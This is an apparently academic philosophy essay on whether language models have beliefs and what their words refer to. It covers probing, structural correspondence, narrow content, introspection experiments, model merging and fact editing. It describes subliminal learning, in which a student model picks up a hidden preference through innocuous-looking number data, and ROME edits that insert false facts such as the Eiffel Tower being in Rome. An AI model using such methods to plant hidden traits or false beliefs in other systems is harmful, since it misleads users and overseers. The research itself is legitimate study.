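Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the state be mostly true on subjects where they expect the model to have true beliefs. This matters because we want a model's beliefs to help explain its success. But accuracy isn't enough. Herrmann and Levinstein tested an earlier probe that was right more than 80% of the time about common facts. When they added negative sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The coherence criterion addresses this failure. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve the negation, and rephrasing the sentence should make no difference.

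Uniformity requires that the same decoding method work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against this in 2023, when they showed that the direction in a network's activations that separates truth from falsehood can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. The last criterion, use, requires that the model rely on the state as one would rely on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If researchers alter the state so that the model takes "umbrellas help keep people dry" to be false, it should recommend something else, such as holding up a newspaper.

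None of these criteria requires a model to have any particular past. Training data matters only when researchers decide which claims to test. Herrmann and Levinstein also consider requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable given its evidence, which would give the past a larger role. Developers control that evidence, so they could trick a model into terrible beliefs, much as Descartes's demon might do to a person. The deceived model could still meet this criterion, but Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy because it is easier to test and better at explaining success. These are good reasons for choosing a measurement, but they don't show that a model's evidence is irrelevant to what it believes, or settle whether beliefs have to be stable over time.

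A historyless model would meet all four criteria exactly as well as its trained duplicate. This is fairly strong evidence that the present parameters can determine an internal state's stance, at least on one reasonable account of belief. We learn much less about content, because Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly set questions of reference aside. They take the meaning of "Peano wrote down axioms for arithmetic" from English and test whether the model treats the sentence as true. Models A and B both do, but the tests don't determine which man their beliefs are about.

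### Relabelling a structure

Structural correspondence seems better able to explain what a state is about, but it faces a simple problem. Suppose a network has four states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and its processing moves from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ to $d$ and back to $a$. We might take the states to represent the compass points and each move to represent a quarter turn clockwise. The table shows this pairing and two others.

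| State | First pairing | Second pairing | Third pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | north | east | spring |
| $b$ | east | south | summer |
| $c$ | south | west | autumn |
| $d$ | west | north | winter |

In the second pairing, every state represents a different direction than it did in the first, but each move is still a quarter turn clockwise. In the third, the states represent the seasons, and each move leads to the next season. Nothing about the four states favours any of these pairings over the others.

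We can pair four states with the four directions in 24 ways, and four of these pairings preserve quarter turns. If we allow any relation at all, all 24 work, because for any pairing we can define a relation that holds between two directions exactly when their paired states are related. The mathematician Max Newman made this objection to structural theories in 1928, and it applies to any other four objects too.

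An experiment has produced something like the second pairing. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 small grids of numbers, each with a single 1, and a few examples of how to describe its position. GPT-3 could name directions that the examples didn't cover, even when the researchers had rotated the grids so that the words no longer had their ordinary directions. The model's structure fitted the rotated world as well as the normal one, and the examples determined which of the two it was describing.

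Adding more structure, such as a fifth state connected to $b$, helps only if we already know what the new state represents. If it represents the sunrise, $b$ must be east, and the second pairing fails. But if it represents the midday sun, which in Europe is in the south, the second pairing still works.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, is more optimistic about structure. Real networks have far more than five states, with irregular relations between them, so a good match is unlikely to be an accident. His best evidence is that researchers have matched the word spaces of two languages without a dictionary and extracted translations from the match. In reply to Newman, he argues that a language model's measure of similarity, the angle between vectors, fixes the relations inside it. He adds that something only counts as a world model if people can recognize its relations,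 such as distance or being a kind of thing.

This seems right about arbitrary relations, but some relabellings preserve ordinary ones. Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves, is an example. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, instead of as black or white. If white moved first and the four starting discs swapped colours, the lists of moves would be the same, because they never mention colour, and training would produce the same network. Nothing inside the network makes its states about black discs rather than white ones. The researchers supplied the colours when they labelled the examples for their probes.

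The probes for latitude and longitude seem to have contributed something similar. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the data used to fit a probe, the probe put that country's places in roughly the right direction relative to the rest of the world, but not in the right position. They take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into ours.

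We can learn more from the structure of Models A and B if we also consider the world around each model. In World A, the state for "Peano" is connected to writing axioms and to the rest of a career that Aldo had and Bruno, who died as a baby, did not. The structure therefore fits Aldo in World A and Bruno in World B. Externalists give the same answer, but here it rests on facts about the two men, not on the models' training. This method works only because what the models have stored is true. Luke's only belief about Peano was that he proved incompleteness, which fits Gödel better, yet Luke was thinking of Peano. Kripke's objection to descriptions therefore applies to structural correspondence too.

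### Does using a structure bring history back?

Williams agrees that structural correspondences are too easy to find, and says that one matters only if the system exploits it, which involves two conditions. First, the system's processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Slight colour differences between the neurons in someone's brain might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences. Second, the match must help explain the system's success. Distances in a frog's neural activity could by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help the frog catch prey.

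Language models probably meet the first condition for at least some relations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some models name a country's capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. When they took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it where the model would otherwise have answered "China", the output shifted towards "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases. For the second condition, Williams cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who moved a model's activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates. The model became much worse at naming the country the city was in. However, Chen and colleagues did not check whether disrupting a match with word statistics would have made the model just as much worse.

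Exploitation would settle the compass example for a robot. If state $a$ makes the robot walk north, and it reaches its charger only by walking north, the second pairing no longer explains its success. In a model that only produces text, $a$ instead makes the model write "north" in the right places. This connects the state to a word, but we still have to say what makes the word refer to a direction.

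The second condition also requires a standard of success, which Williams takes from training, so the past matters again. But training history supplies only part of the answer, because a model could succeed equally well with states about Aldo or about Bruno, whether its task is to continue text plausibly or to answer truthfully.

A standard of success could also come from elsewhere. Williams notes that Jacqueline Harding, who has proposed criteria for finding representations in language models, is content to stipulate the task. That is enough to run an experiment, but if the stipulation determines content, two researchers who choose different tasks could both be right to attribute different contents to the same state. According to Søgaard, Frances Egan raises a similar worry about the theory by Nicholas Shea that Williams builds on. Shea requires a correspondence to explain a system's success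 directly, and which explanation counts as direct seems to depend partly on which is simplest. Egan finds it hard to see how a pragmatic consideration like simplicity could determine what a state represents. We could also take the standard from the people who now use the model. So requiring exploitation means looking beyond the parameters for a standard of success, though not necessarily to history.

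### Narrow content and descriptions

If the parameters don't settle everything a model believes, Chalmers suggests three ways for researchers to handle the rest. They could also work from facts about the model's environment, though it isn't obvious in advance how to specify these, and some may be unknown. They could limit themselves to narrow content, which depends only on the model's internal states. Or they could combine the two, using facts about the environment where they have them and descriptions where they don't. For example, an interpreter who didn't know what a model's "water" referred to could report a belief about "the clear liquid around here".

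We can think of the narrow content of a name as a rule that gives a referent for each environment. For the shared state of Models A and B, the rule would be

$$N(\text{World A}) = \text{Aldo}, \qquad N(\text{World B}) = \text{Bruno}.$$

The two models have the same rule and differ only in the environment we apply it to. The rule does not specify whether this should be the environment the training text came from or the one in which people now use the model, so people who disagree about how much training history matters can still agree about narrow content.

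The main argument for narrow content is that it seems to be all we need to predict behaviour. Models A and B give the same outputs for the same inputs, so the difference between Aldo and Bruno can't explain any difference in their outputs. Someone who fears that an AI system plans to poison the water supply needs to know that it aims to poison the liquid in the pipes, but it hardly matters whether its concept of water picks out H2O or XYZ. Chalmers believes that all mental states have both narrow and wide content, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability.

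One difficulty is how to state narrow content. Suppose we use the description "the clear liquid around here". Burge's argument about arthritis seems to apply to "liquid" too, since a community could use that word slightly differently. We could replace "liquid" with a further description, but if we did this for every word, we would have only a pattern of relations that could fit many different things. In practice we can stop much earlier, at words whose reference nobody doubts, but then the description isn't strictly narrow.

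Narrow content is also hard to compare between models. If it depends on a state's whole inferential role, even one more step of training could slightly change the content of almost every concept, and two successive versions of a model might share no beliefs. Defenders of narrow content need to say how similar two roles must be for their contents to count as the same.

Another objection is that a rule like $N$ is neither true nor false until we supply an environment, so it may not be the content of a belief. This is less convincing, because the meaning of "I am hungry" is also a rule of this kind. Whether that sentence is true depends on who is speaking, but nobody thinks it lacks meaning. Still, the objection does show that narrow content alone doesn't determine which man a model's belief about Peano is about. We have to know that before we can look up his life and check whether the belief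 is true.

### Søgaard's six positions

Søgaard sorts the debate about language models into five standard positions and adds his own. He distinguishes inferential meaning, the relations between expressions, from reference, which connects expressions with the world. He also separates internal sources of reference, such as a model's structure, from external ones, such as the people who wrote its training text. The last column of the table shows what each position seems to imply about duplicate models.

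| Position | Source of reference | Can different pasts give duplicates different referents? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have only syntax | None | No |
| 2. Models have only inferential meaning | None | No |
| 3. Models refer through their structure | Internal | No |
| 4. Models refer through communication chains | External | Yes |
| 5. Only chatbots refer, through human feedback | External | Yes |
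| 6. Models refer in both ways (Søgaard's view) | Internal and external | Yes, for some concepts |

Søgaard doubts that the first position differs from the second. Models draw inferences they cannot have memorized, and he suspects that people who call this mere syntax would, if pressed, accept that it is inferential meaning. He puts Coelho Mollo and Millière in his fifth group, which simplifies their view a little, because they tentatively allow that pretraining can be enough in limited domains.

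One of his examples shows why external causes alone can't explain what a model understands. Two models learn from the same text but start from different random parameters. Both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on a connection between slamming and doors, and the other on a connection between Benny and doors. The first seems to understand the sentence better. This difference is in the models' parameters, since the communication chains behind both models are the same.

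Søgaard objects to the fifth position by imagining a pretrained model that is already so good at conversation that fine-tuning leaves all its parameters unchanged. The fifth position implies that the fine-tuned chatbot refers and the original model does not, although the two are identical. He finds this absurd. But he also thinks that communication chains are the natural way to fix the reference of proper names, and Models A and B have identical parameters and different chains. So his own view seems to imply that "Peano" refers to Aldo for one model and to Bruno for the other. He could reply that the fine-tuning had no effect on anything, whereas Aldo and Bruno each helped to cause the text that shaped a model. That distinction seems reasonable, but anyone who draws it can no longer object to the fifth position just because it treats identical models differently.

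## How use after training could change content

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters before release, but people then use the model for months or years, telling it about new events, connecting it to search engines and giving it work to do. Externalists have a reason to think this use could change what the model's standing beliefs are about, because they generally think a person's words can come to refer to something new through use, without the person noticing. If content came only from the parameters and the training behind them, later use could not have this effect.

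### Slow switching

If someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth overnight, his thoughts about water are still about H2O the next morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) says that if he stays, and gets used to saying "water" around XYZ and talking with Twin Earthians about it, his word gradually comes to refer to XYZ. Philosophers call this slow switching, and Tyler Burge and Paul Boghossian made it famous in the late 1980s. A milder case on Earth involves "chicory" and "endive", which swap meanings between American and British English. The two plants look alike to an untrained eye, so an American who has lived in London for years may be thinking about a different plant under the same name.

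It isn't obvious whether Oscar's new concept replaces the old one or exists alongside it, and Boghossian's *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) allows for either. Suppose Oscar says that he drinks only water now, but that years ago he drank water with gin in it. He drinks XYZ now and drank H2O then, yet he seems to use "water" in one sense throughout.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports two suggestions about what Oscar means by "water" after he moves from Earth to another planet. Jane Heal thinks that remembered samples set the standard for what else a word for a kind of stuff applies to. In his first few days, Oscar would explain "water" by mentioning last week's bath on Earth as well as the glass in front of him. On her view, the switch is complete when samples from the new planet have become the standard. Sanford Goldberg suggests interpreting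 Oscar by his current surroundings unless there is a reason not to, such as that he has only just arrived or means to report a particular event on Earth.

### What could play this part for a model

Oscar's brain changes during a slow switch because he forms memories of XYZ, but a model with fixed parameters forms no such memories. If Heal is right, a model that starts every conversation afresh is always in the position Oscar was in on his first morning after the switch, however long people have used it.

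Suppose Model A, trained on text about Aldo, is now used in World B, where people call Bruno "Peano". If Koch is right, a user's question about Peano could make the name refer to Bruno in the model's reply, but only until the conversation ends. This could change the content of the model's active judgments without affecting the standing beliefs in its parameters.

Stored memory is more like what Oscar has. Some chatbots run with software that saves notes and adds them to later prompts, and in World B these notes would gradually fill with information from Bruno. If Evans was right that a name refers to the dominant source of the speaker's information, "Peano" could stop referring to Aldo and start referring to Bruno once the notes outweighed the information in the parameters. This might never happen for a famous mathematician, but a page of notes might be enough for someone mentioned in two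 sentences of the training text. A search engine would have a similar effect, and a camera could even show the model samples of the local water.

The community of users might also change a model's content without changing the model or its notes. Suppose a British greengrocer uses a model that has learned only American English. When it recommends chicory, customers buy the wrong plant. On the first day, we would probably say that the model has a true belief about one plant but uses the wrong word for it in Britain, as we would say of an American visitor. A year later the model's dispositions are the same, so it is hard to see why we should describe it differently. The customers determine what "chicory" means in the shop, but that doesn't seem enough to determine what the model believes.

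### Names that appear in no training text

Use can also give a model something new to refer to. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) presents this as a problem for "bibliotechnism", the view that language models are a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press, and have no beliefs or intentions. On this view, a model's words refer only derivatively, because people used them to refer first. The names in a photocopied biography refer in this way, even if nobody meant to copy the page.

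Bibliotechnism can explain new sentences without much difficulty. A simple program that swaps one name for another might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it is meaningful because its name and form both come from text that people wrote. New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had ever called him that. In a second task, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it and uses the names to describe it. No training text could have used those names for those parts, because the picture didn't exist. They did not test this task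 systematically, but current models can do it easily.

If these names refer only derivatively, they must get their reference from some person's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups who might supply them. The raters in fine-tuning are poor candidates because models without that training can probably do the tasks well enough too. The model's creators might have intended all its words to be meaningful. But suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful names. The user who wrote the prompt might intend the new name to refer, but a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance. Lederman and Mahowald find readers the most promising group. However, readers would understand the same words just as well if the wind had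 written them in sand, even though the words would then mean nothing.

Lederman and Mahowald think it is simpler to suppose that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, and that this would also explain how it answers further questions about Starlight. For an interpretationist, who thinks a system has whatever attitudes best explain its behaviour, this is evidence that the model has intentions. They conclude only that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should become somewhat more confident that language models have attitudes.

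The Starlight example is weaker than the picture. GPT-4 described Starlight in words that people already used to refer, so the name could refer to whoever fits the description. The fit isn't perfect, since GPT-4 also credited Starlight with a famous pamphlet supporting the third estate, and the best-known one was by Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The text also doesn't show that GPT-4 had settled on Robespierre before it wrote the later clues. The argument about the two teams assumes that the makers' purposes can't determine whether a model's words refer, which is false on some historical theories.

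A model with no training history could do the picture task exactly as well as its trained duplicate. If naming part of a picture is enough for reference, the model's new word would refer to that part even though the model was never trained. But what happened earlier in the conversation might still affect what the word refers to. Suppose two copies of a model draw the same picture in separate conversations and both name the same corner "Zeb". The copies are in identical states, yet each seems to be talking about its own drawing. Someone might reply that both are talking about a single shape that appears in both drawings, just as the same character appears in two copies of a novel.

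### How much interaction a historyless model would need

Davidson allowed that Swampman could come to have thoughts once he acquired a causal history. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a more specific answer by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. On his view, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Landau and Keren think language models could acquire content in a similar way.

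Suppose developers continue to train a historyless model. At each step they shrink every weight by a small fraction $d$ and add a correction $c_k$ based on feedback. A weight that started with the chance value $w_0$ is then, after $n$ steps,

$$w_n = (1-d)^n\, w_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} (1-d)^{\,n-1-k}\, c_k.$$

The first term is what remains of the chance value, and the sum is what feedback has contributed. If $d$ is 0.00001, the first term halves in about 69,000 steps. The weight itself may hardly change in that time, because the corrections replace what the shrinking removes. A connection could therefore start out entirely accidental and become mostly the result of feedback, while doing the same thing throughout. The formula doesn't mark a point at which content appears, so a defender of Shea's view should probably say that content becomes settled gradually.

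If a model's parameters are fixed, feedback can't stabilise particular states in them, though it can still affect a conversation. A model might write some code, get an error message when the code is run, and try again until a version works. That version stays in the conversation because it worked, but it is a piece of text, not a state in the parameters. A company might also keep a model in service because its answers are good. The model's states would then persist partly because of their success, but this would favour all of them at once, including useless ones, so it would do little to explain what any particular state represents. A model with no training history and fixed parameters might therefore answer questions for years without its standing states acquiring settled content.

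### Which part of an agent has the belief

Many AI systems now combine a language model with stored memory and tools to carry out long tasks. In a blog post about their earlier paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has content in such a system. It might be the language model, the temporary state of the whole system, a part that makes plans, or the repeated cycle of using tools. They suggest that different parts may get their content from different histories.

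A language model that books travel might save the note "Anna prefers the night train" in March and use it to book her a night train in June. The model's parameters contain nothing about Anna. If anything has the belief, it seems to be the model and the notes together. The belief would disappear if someone deleted the note, but it would probably survive if the company replaced the model with a newer one.

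Suppose two travel companies run agents on the same model, and each has saved an identical note about a different Anna. The agents have the same parameters and files, but each books tickets for its own customer. This doesn't require an enormous coincidence, as the story of Aldo and Bruno does. Each note is about a particular Anna because she wrote to that company in March, so the difference doesn't come from training. An internalist can say that the two agents share a narrow belief about "the customer called Anna", but the companies need to know which Anna each note is about, and the files alone don't settle that.

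Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that controlling a robot is enough to give a language model new powers of reference. They think training has to connect perception and action with success, as it does in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. This follows from their requirement that selection or learning give a state its function. Someone who thinks content needs only causal contact with the world could reasonably disagree.

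### Could a model know what it believes?

If a model's past helps determine what it believes, the model might have to know its past to know its beliefs. Boghossian raises this problem for people by imagining coins that all look and weigh the same but whose value depends on which mint made them. Nobody could tell a coin's value by examining it. Likewise, if a thought's content depends on its relations to things outside the thinker, examining the thought shouldn't reveal its content. Duplicate models with different pasts closely resemble these coins.

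One reply is that knowledge doesn't require ruling out every far-fetched possibility. You can know that you are holding a dime without checking that it isn't counterfeit. Boghossian answers that if slow switching really happens to someone, the other possibility is no longer far-fetched, and they can't rule it out just by thinking. He also argues that once the switch has replaced Oscar's old concept, Oscar can't say what he was thinking on Earth, although he hasn't forgotten anything. Boghossian infers that Oscar never knew. But Oscar might have known and then lost that knowledge when he lost the concept, without forgetting anything.

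Internalists face the problem too. Boghossian points out that most of them think a thought's content depends on its role in causing other thoughts and actions, and nobody can discover that role just by inspecting the thought. He regards the problem as a paradox he can't solve, and doesn't conclude from it that people don't know their own minds.

Davidson rejects the picture of thoughts as objects that the mind looks at. A speaker's words get their meaning from the things she regularly applies them to, so she can't be misapplying them most of the time. An interpreter has to work out what she means, but the speaker isn't in a position to wonder whether she generally uses her own words for the right things. Burge adds that some judgments make themselves true. Someone who judges "I am thinking that water is wet" thereby thinks that water is wet, whatever "water" refers to. Boghossian objects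 that this covers very little of what we know about ourselves. A person can be wrong when they judge that they believe or fear something, or about what they were thinking a moment ago.

If Model A says that it believes Peano wrote down axioms, "Peano" presumably refers to the same man in the report as in the belief, so the report can be about the right man even if the model can't tell Aldo from Bruno. The report could still be false, because the model might not rely on the claim about Peano when it answers other questions. Davidson also assumes a speaker who regularly applies words to things, and it is less clear how his answer applies to a model that mostly responds to other words.

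### What introspection experiments can show

Researchers have begun to test whether models have privileged access to their own states, meaning a way of knowing about them that outside observers lack. Accurate reports alone don't establish such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that correctly reported its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But a different model could work out the temperature equally well from the same text.

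Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to exclude such clues by changing a model's activations directly. In one example, Lindsey subtracted the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters, then added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question about whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported the injection before they had written anything that could have revealed it to them. Lindsey emphasizes that the models usually failed.

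In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most favourable layer for each measure, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections but correctly named only 13.9%, counting only coherent answers. It gave no false alarms in 30 trials without an injection. When it named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. Such detection would be a poor basis for knowing the content of one's own thoughts.

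Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models recognise injections as injections. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and four open models often reported these as injections too. However, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found evidence that, before answering, a model processes information about its internal state and regulates how it reports that information. Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3% when the researchers simply asked about it, but better prompts made detection much more reliable. The overall evidence for privileged access seems mixed, as *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes.

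Newer models may be much better at introspection, but this would not help them tell which history they had. Models A and B are equally likely to give any particular report, so a report can't help us tell which of them gave it. Injecting a concept doesn't change this, provided the researchers do the same thing to both models.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews studies in which models could sometimes describe a policy they had learned from examples, even though no one had stated it to them. A model that has learned to take risks, for example, may describe itself as a risk-taker. A duplicate with the same parameters but no training history would say the same and be right about its own dispositions, so the description alone doesn't reveal a model's past. If both models also said they had learned to take risks in training, only the trained one would be right.

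A model could still learn about its training from its developers' records, as people learn about their own births from their parents. Such records would not be enough for Models A and B, because nobody in either world recorded that there was a second baby.

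## Models that were copied, merged, edited or generated

The duplicate models discussed so far have mostly been imaginary, but developers already go beyond the usual pretraining and fine-tuning by copying parameters, averaging them, editing single facts into them and sometimes writing them by hand. Most of these methods change the parameters as well as the history, so experiments on the resulting models can show how a model's present states vary with the way it was made, but not whether two identical states could differ in content. The researchers who run these experiments rarely discuss theories of content, so we mostly have to infer what each theory implies.

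### Copies

When someone downloads a model, their computer copies its parameters exactly. Nobody has trained the copy, but its parameters have their values because training gave the original those values. If the training had gone differently, the copy would be different too. A model with no training history would match the original only by luck, so a copied model isn't a real-life Swampman.

The main accounts of content presumably all treat a copied model like the original. Present-state accounts have to, because the parameters are the same. The chain of communication that links a name to its referent can run through a copied file as it does through a reprinted book. A downloaded file is also clearly a copy in the sense that *Learning and Selection* requires, so its states should keep their functions, as hearts do in animals that inherit them.

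Copying may create the competition between variants that pretraining lacks. People download good models more often than bad ones and fine-tune the copies into new variants, which looks a lot like natural selection. But this selection acts on whole models, so it would explain little about what any particular state represents.

### Averages

Developers often fine-tune several copies of a pretrained network with different settings and keep the best one. *Model soups* (2022) describes an alternative, which is to average their parameters:

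$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i.$$

The result is often better than the best single network, and it takes no longer to run.

Two networks can compute the same function even though averaging their parameters produces a network that computes a different one. Suppose a network has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and computes $f(x) = abx$. A version with $a = b = 1$ and a version with $a = b = -1$ both return their input, but their average has $a = b = 0$ and always returns 0. Averaging works better for networks that started from the same pretrained parameters, because fine-tuning usually leaves them close together. Still, on a present-state account, we would have to test a merged model to learn what it believes, even if the original models agreed about everything.

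Merged models are also a problem for the chain account. Suppose two hospitals fine-tune the same model on their own records, each hospital has a Dr Lee, and someone averages the parameters of the two resulting models. On Evans's theory, a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. Here the two doctors have contributed about equally, so it may be indeterminate which of them the merged model's "Dr Lee" refers to.

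Merged models are a problem for function-based accounts because no training step produced the merged values. If a weight is 0.4 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it is 0.5 in the average, and feedback has never acted on a network with that value. But unlike the can opener that came together by accident, which had no function as a whole, a merged model has parts that keep the positions, and often the roles, they had before. A child's heart likewise has the function of pumping blood, even though it isn't exactly like either parent's.

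### Learning from another model

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model. In one common method, the student's loss for each token is

$$L = -\sum_{w} p_{\text{teacher}}(w)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(w),$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token $w$. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Poland, the student does best by giving it 0.9 too, whichever city is really the capital. So on a function-based account, the student's states would primarily have the function of matching the teacher, even if the teacher's own training rewarded truth. On the chain account, distillation only adds a link between the student and the people who first used the names.

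In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can also pick up traits that its training data never mentions. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that wasn't just numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model that hadn't been told to love owls had no such effect.

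The effect depended on a shared starting point. It mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters.

A toy example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher network and a student network each have two parameters, $u$ and $v$, which start at 0. A network's tendency to write certain numbers is $u + v$, and its liking for owls is $u$. The teacher is trained to like owls by raising $u$ to 1, which also raises its number tendency to 1. The student is trained to match only the number tendency. Gradient descent raises $u$ and $v$ equally, because they affect the numbers equally, and stops when each is 0.5. The student's liking for owls has therefore risen from 0 to 0.5 without any training on owls. In a network where the liking for owls was $u - v$, the student's liking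 would have stayed at 0.

More generally, let $\Delta_T$ be a small change that separates the teacher's parameters from the shared starting point, and let the matrix $J$ record how strongly each output depends on each parameter. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small step is approximately $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, and so

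$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\,\lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar theorem, but it doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment, in which the teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only by an instruction.

### What makes the preference about owls?

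Suppose the student really does like owls. Its past includes the instruction to the teacher, the lists of numbers, and the ordinary text from its own pretraining. Any of these might seem to be what makes the preference about owls.

The instruction explains why the student came to favour owls over eagles. If Cloud and colleagues had told the teacher to love eagles, it would have written different numbers, and the student would probably have favoured eagles. But the instruction seems only to have caused the preference, as radiation causes cancer, without supplying its content. The numbers don't seem to supply the content either, since nobody has ever used them to refer to owls. On the chain account, the content would come from the student's pretraining text, whose writers had used "owl" for owls. Fine-tuning then changed the student's attitude towards something it could already represent.

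The twin-text case separates these influences more sharply. Suppose someone in World A instructs Model A to admire Peano, who in that world is Aldo. The numbers Model A then writes somehow reach World B, where someone fine-tunes Model B on them. The two models have the same parameters, so the admiration should transfer. On the chain account, however, Model B will admire Bruno, the man its own training text is about, so the numbers would pass on the admiration but not its object.

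The student's preference is harder to accommodate on function-based accounts. Fine-tuning kept the changes to the student's parameters because they helped it predict numbers, so its liking for owls was a by-product, like the noise a heart makes. Under a strict theory of selected functions, the student could still represent owls, thanks to pretraining, but it would be hard to justify the claim that it wants anything to do with them. On a present-state account, the preference can be genuine if it plays the right part in what the student does. So far the evidence for that is thin, since naming a favourite animal is much weaker evidence than, say, steering a user's donation towards an owl sanctuary. But if a model did start doing that, it would be strange to deny that it had the preference just because it had learned it from numbers.

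### Is the Eiffel Tower in Rome?

Researchers can also change a single fact in a model without retraining it. The best-known early method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They scrambled the model's internal states for the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that it became less likely to answer "Seattle". Then they restored individual states to see which ones made the answer likely again. Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the model's original answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

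ROME therefore alters one matrix, $W$, in a middle layer. This part of the network takes a vector $k$ that stands for the subject and returns $Wk$, which carries information about it. In simplified form, the edit is

$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^\top,$$

where $k_*$ is the vector for "Eiffel Tower", scaled to length 1, and $v_*$ is a vector that makes the model answer "Rome". The new matrix turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and treats any vector at right angles to $k_*$ as before. After the edit, the model wrote that the tower was across from St Peter's Basilica.

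Meng and colleagues tested several editing methods on GPT-2 XL with thousands of false statements. The table shows how often the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, how often it still did so with a reworded prompt, and how often it kept the right answer for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

| Method | New answer | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
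|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the edit) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

*But is it really in Rome?*, a post that Chalmers cites as Thibodeau (2022), gives reason to doubt that these results show a change in what the model believed. The edit worked only when the prompt included the words "Eiffel Tower". With other prompts, the model still treated the tower as being in Paris. A similar edit about where cheese comes from had no effect on "fromage", though it did affect some individual cheeses. The formula suggests that this happens because the output for any other vector $k$ changes by $(k \cdot k_*)(v_* - Wk_*)$, so an edit affects another description of the same thing only if the two vectors overlap. Meng and colleagues also point out that the edits work in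 one direction, and that changing what the model associates with Seattle as well as with the Space Needle takes two edits.

Edits can also change answers they should leave alone. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome and found that mentioning the Louvre made the model put Obama's birthplace in Rome too. They also repeated a test on similar subjects with the edited statement placed before each question. Adding the statement lowered GPT-2 XL's score from 0.76 to 0.14 after a ROME edit, compared with a drop from 0.78 to 0.52 for the unedited model.

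Newer methods have not obviously solved the problem. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them with simple negations. After an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". This looks more like a link between two words than a belief about a person. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), however, compares a network's internal features before and after the Eiffel Tower edit. Features connected with Roman history appeared and features connected with French history disappeared, so the change isn't confined to a single word. But the Roman history features might well become active whenever a network is about to write "Rome".

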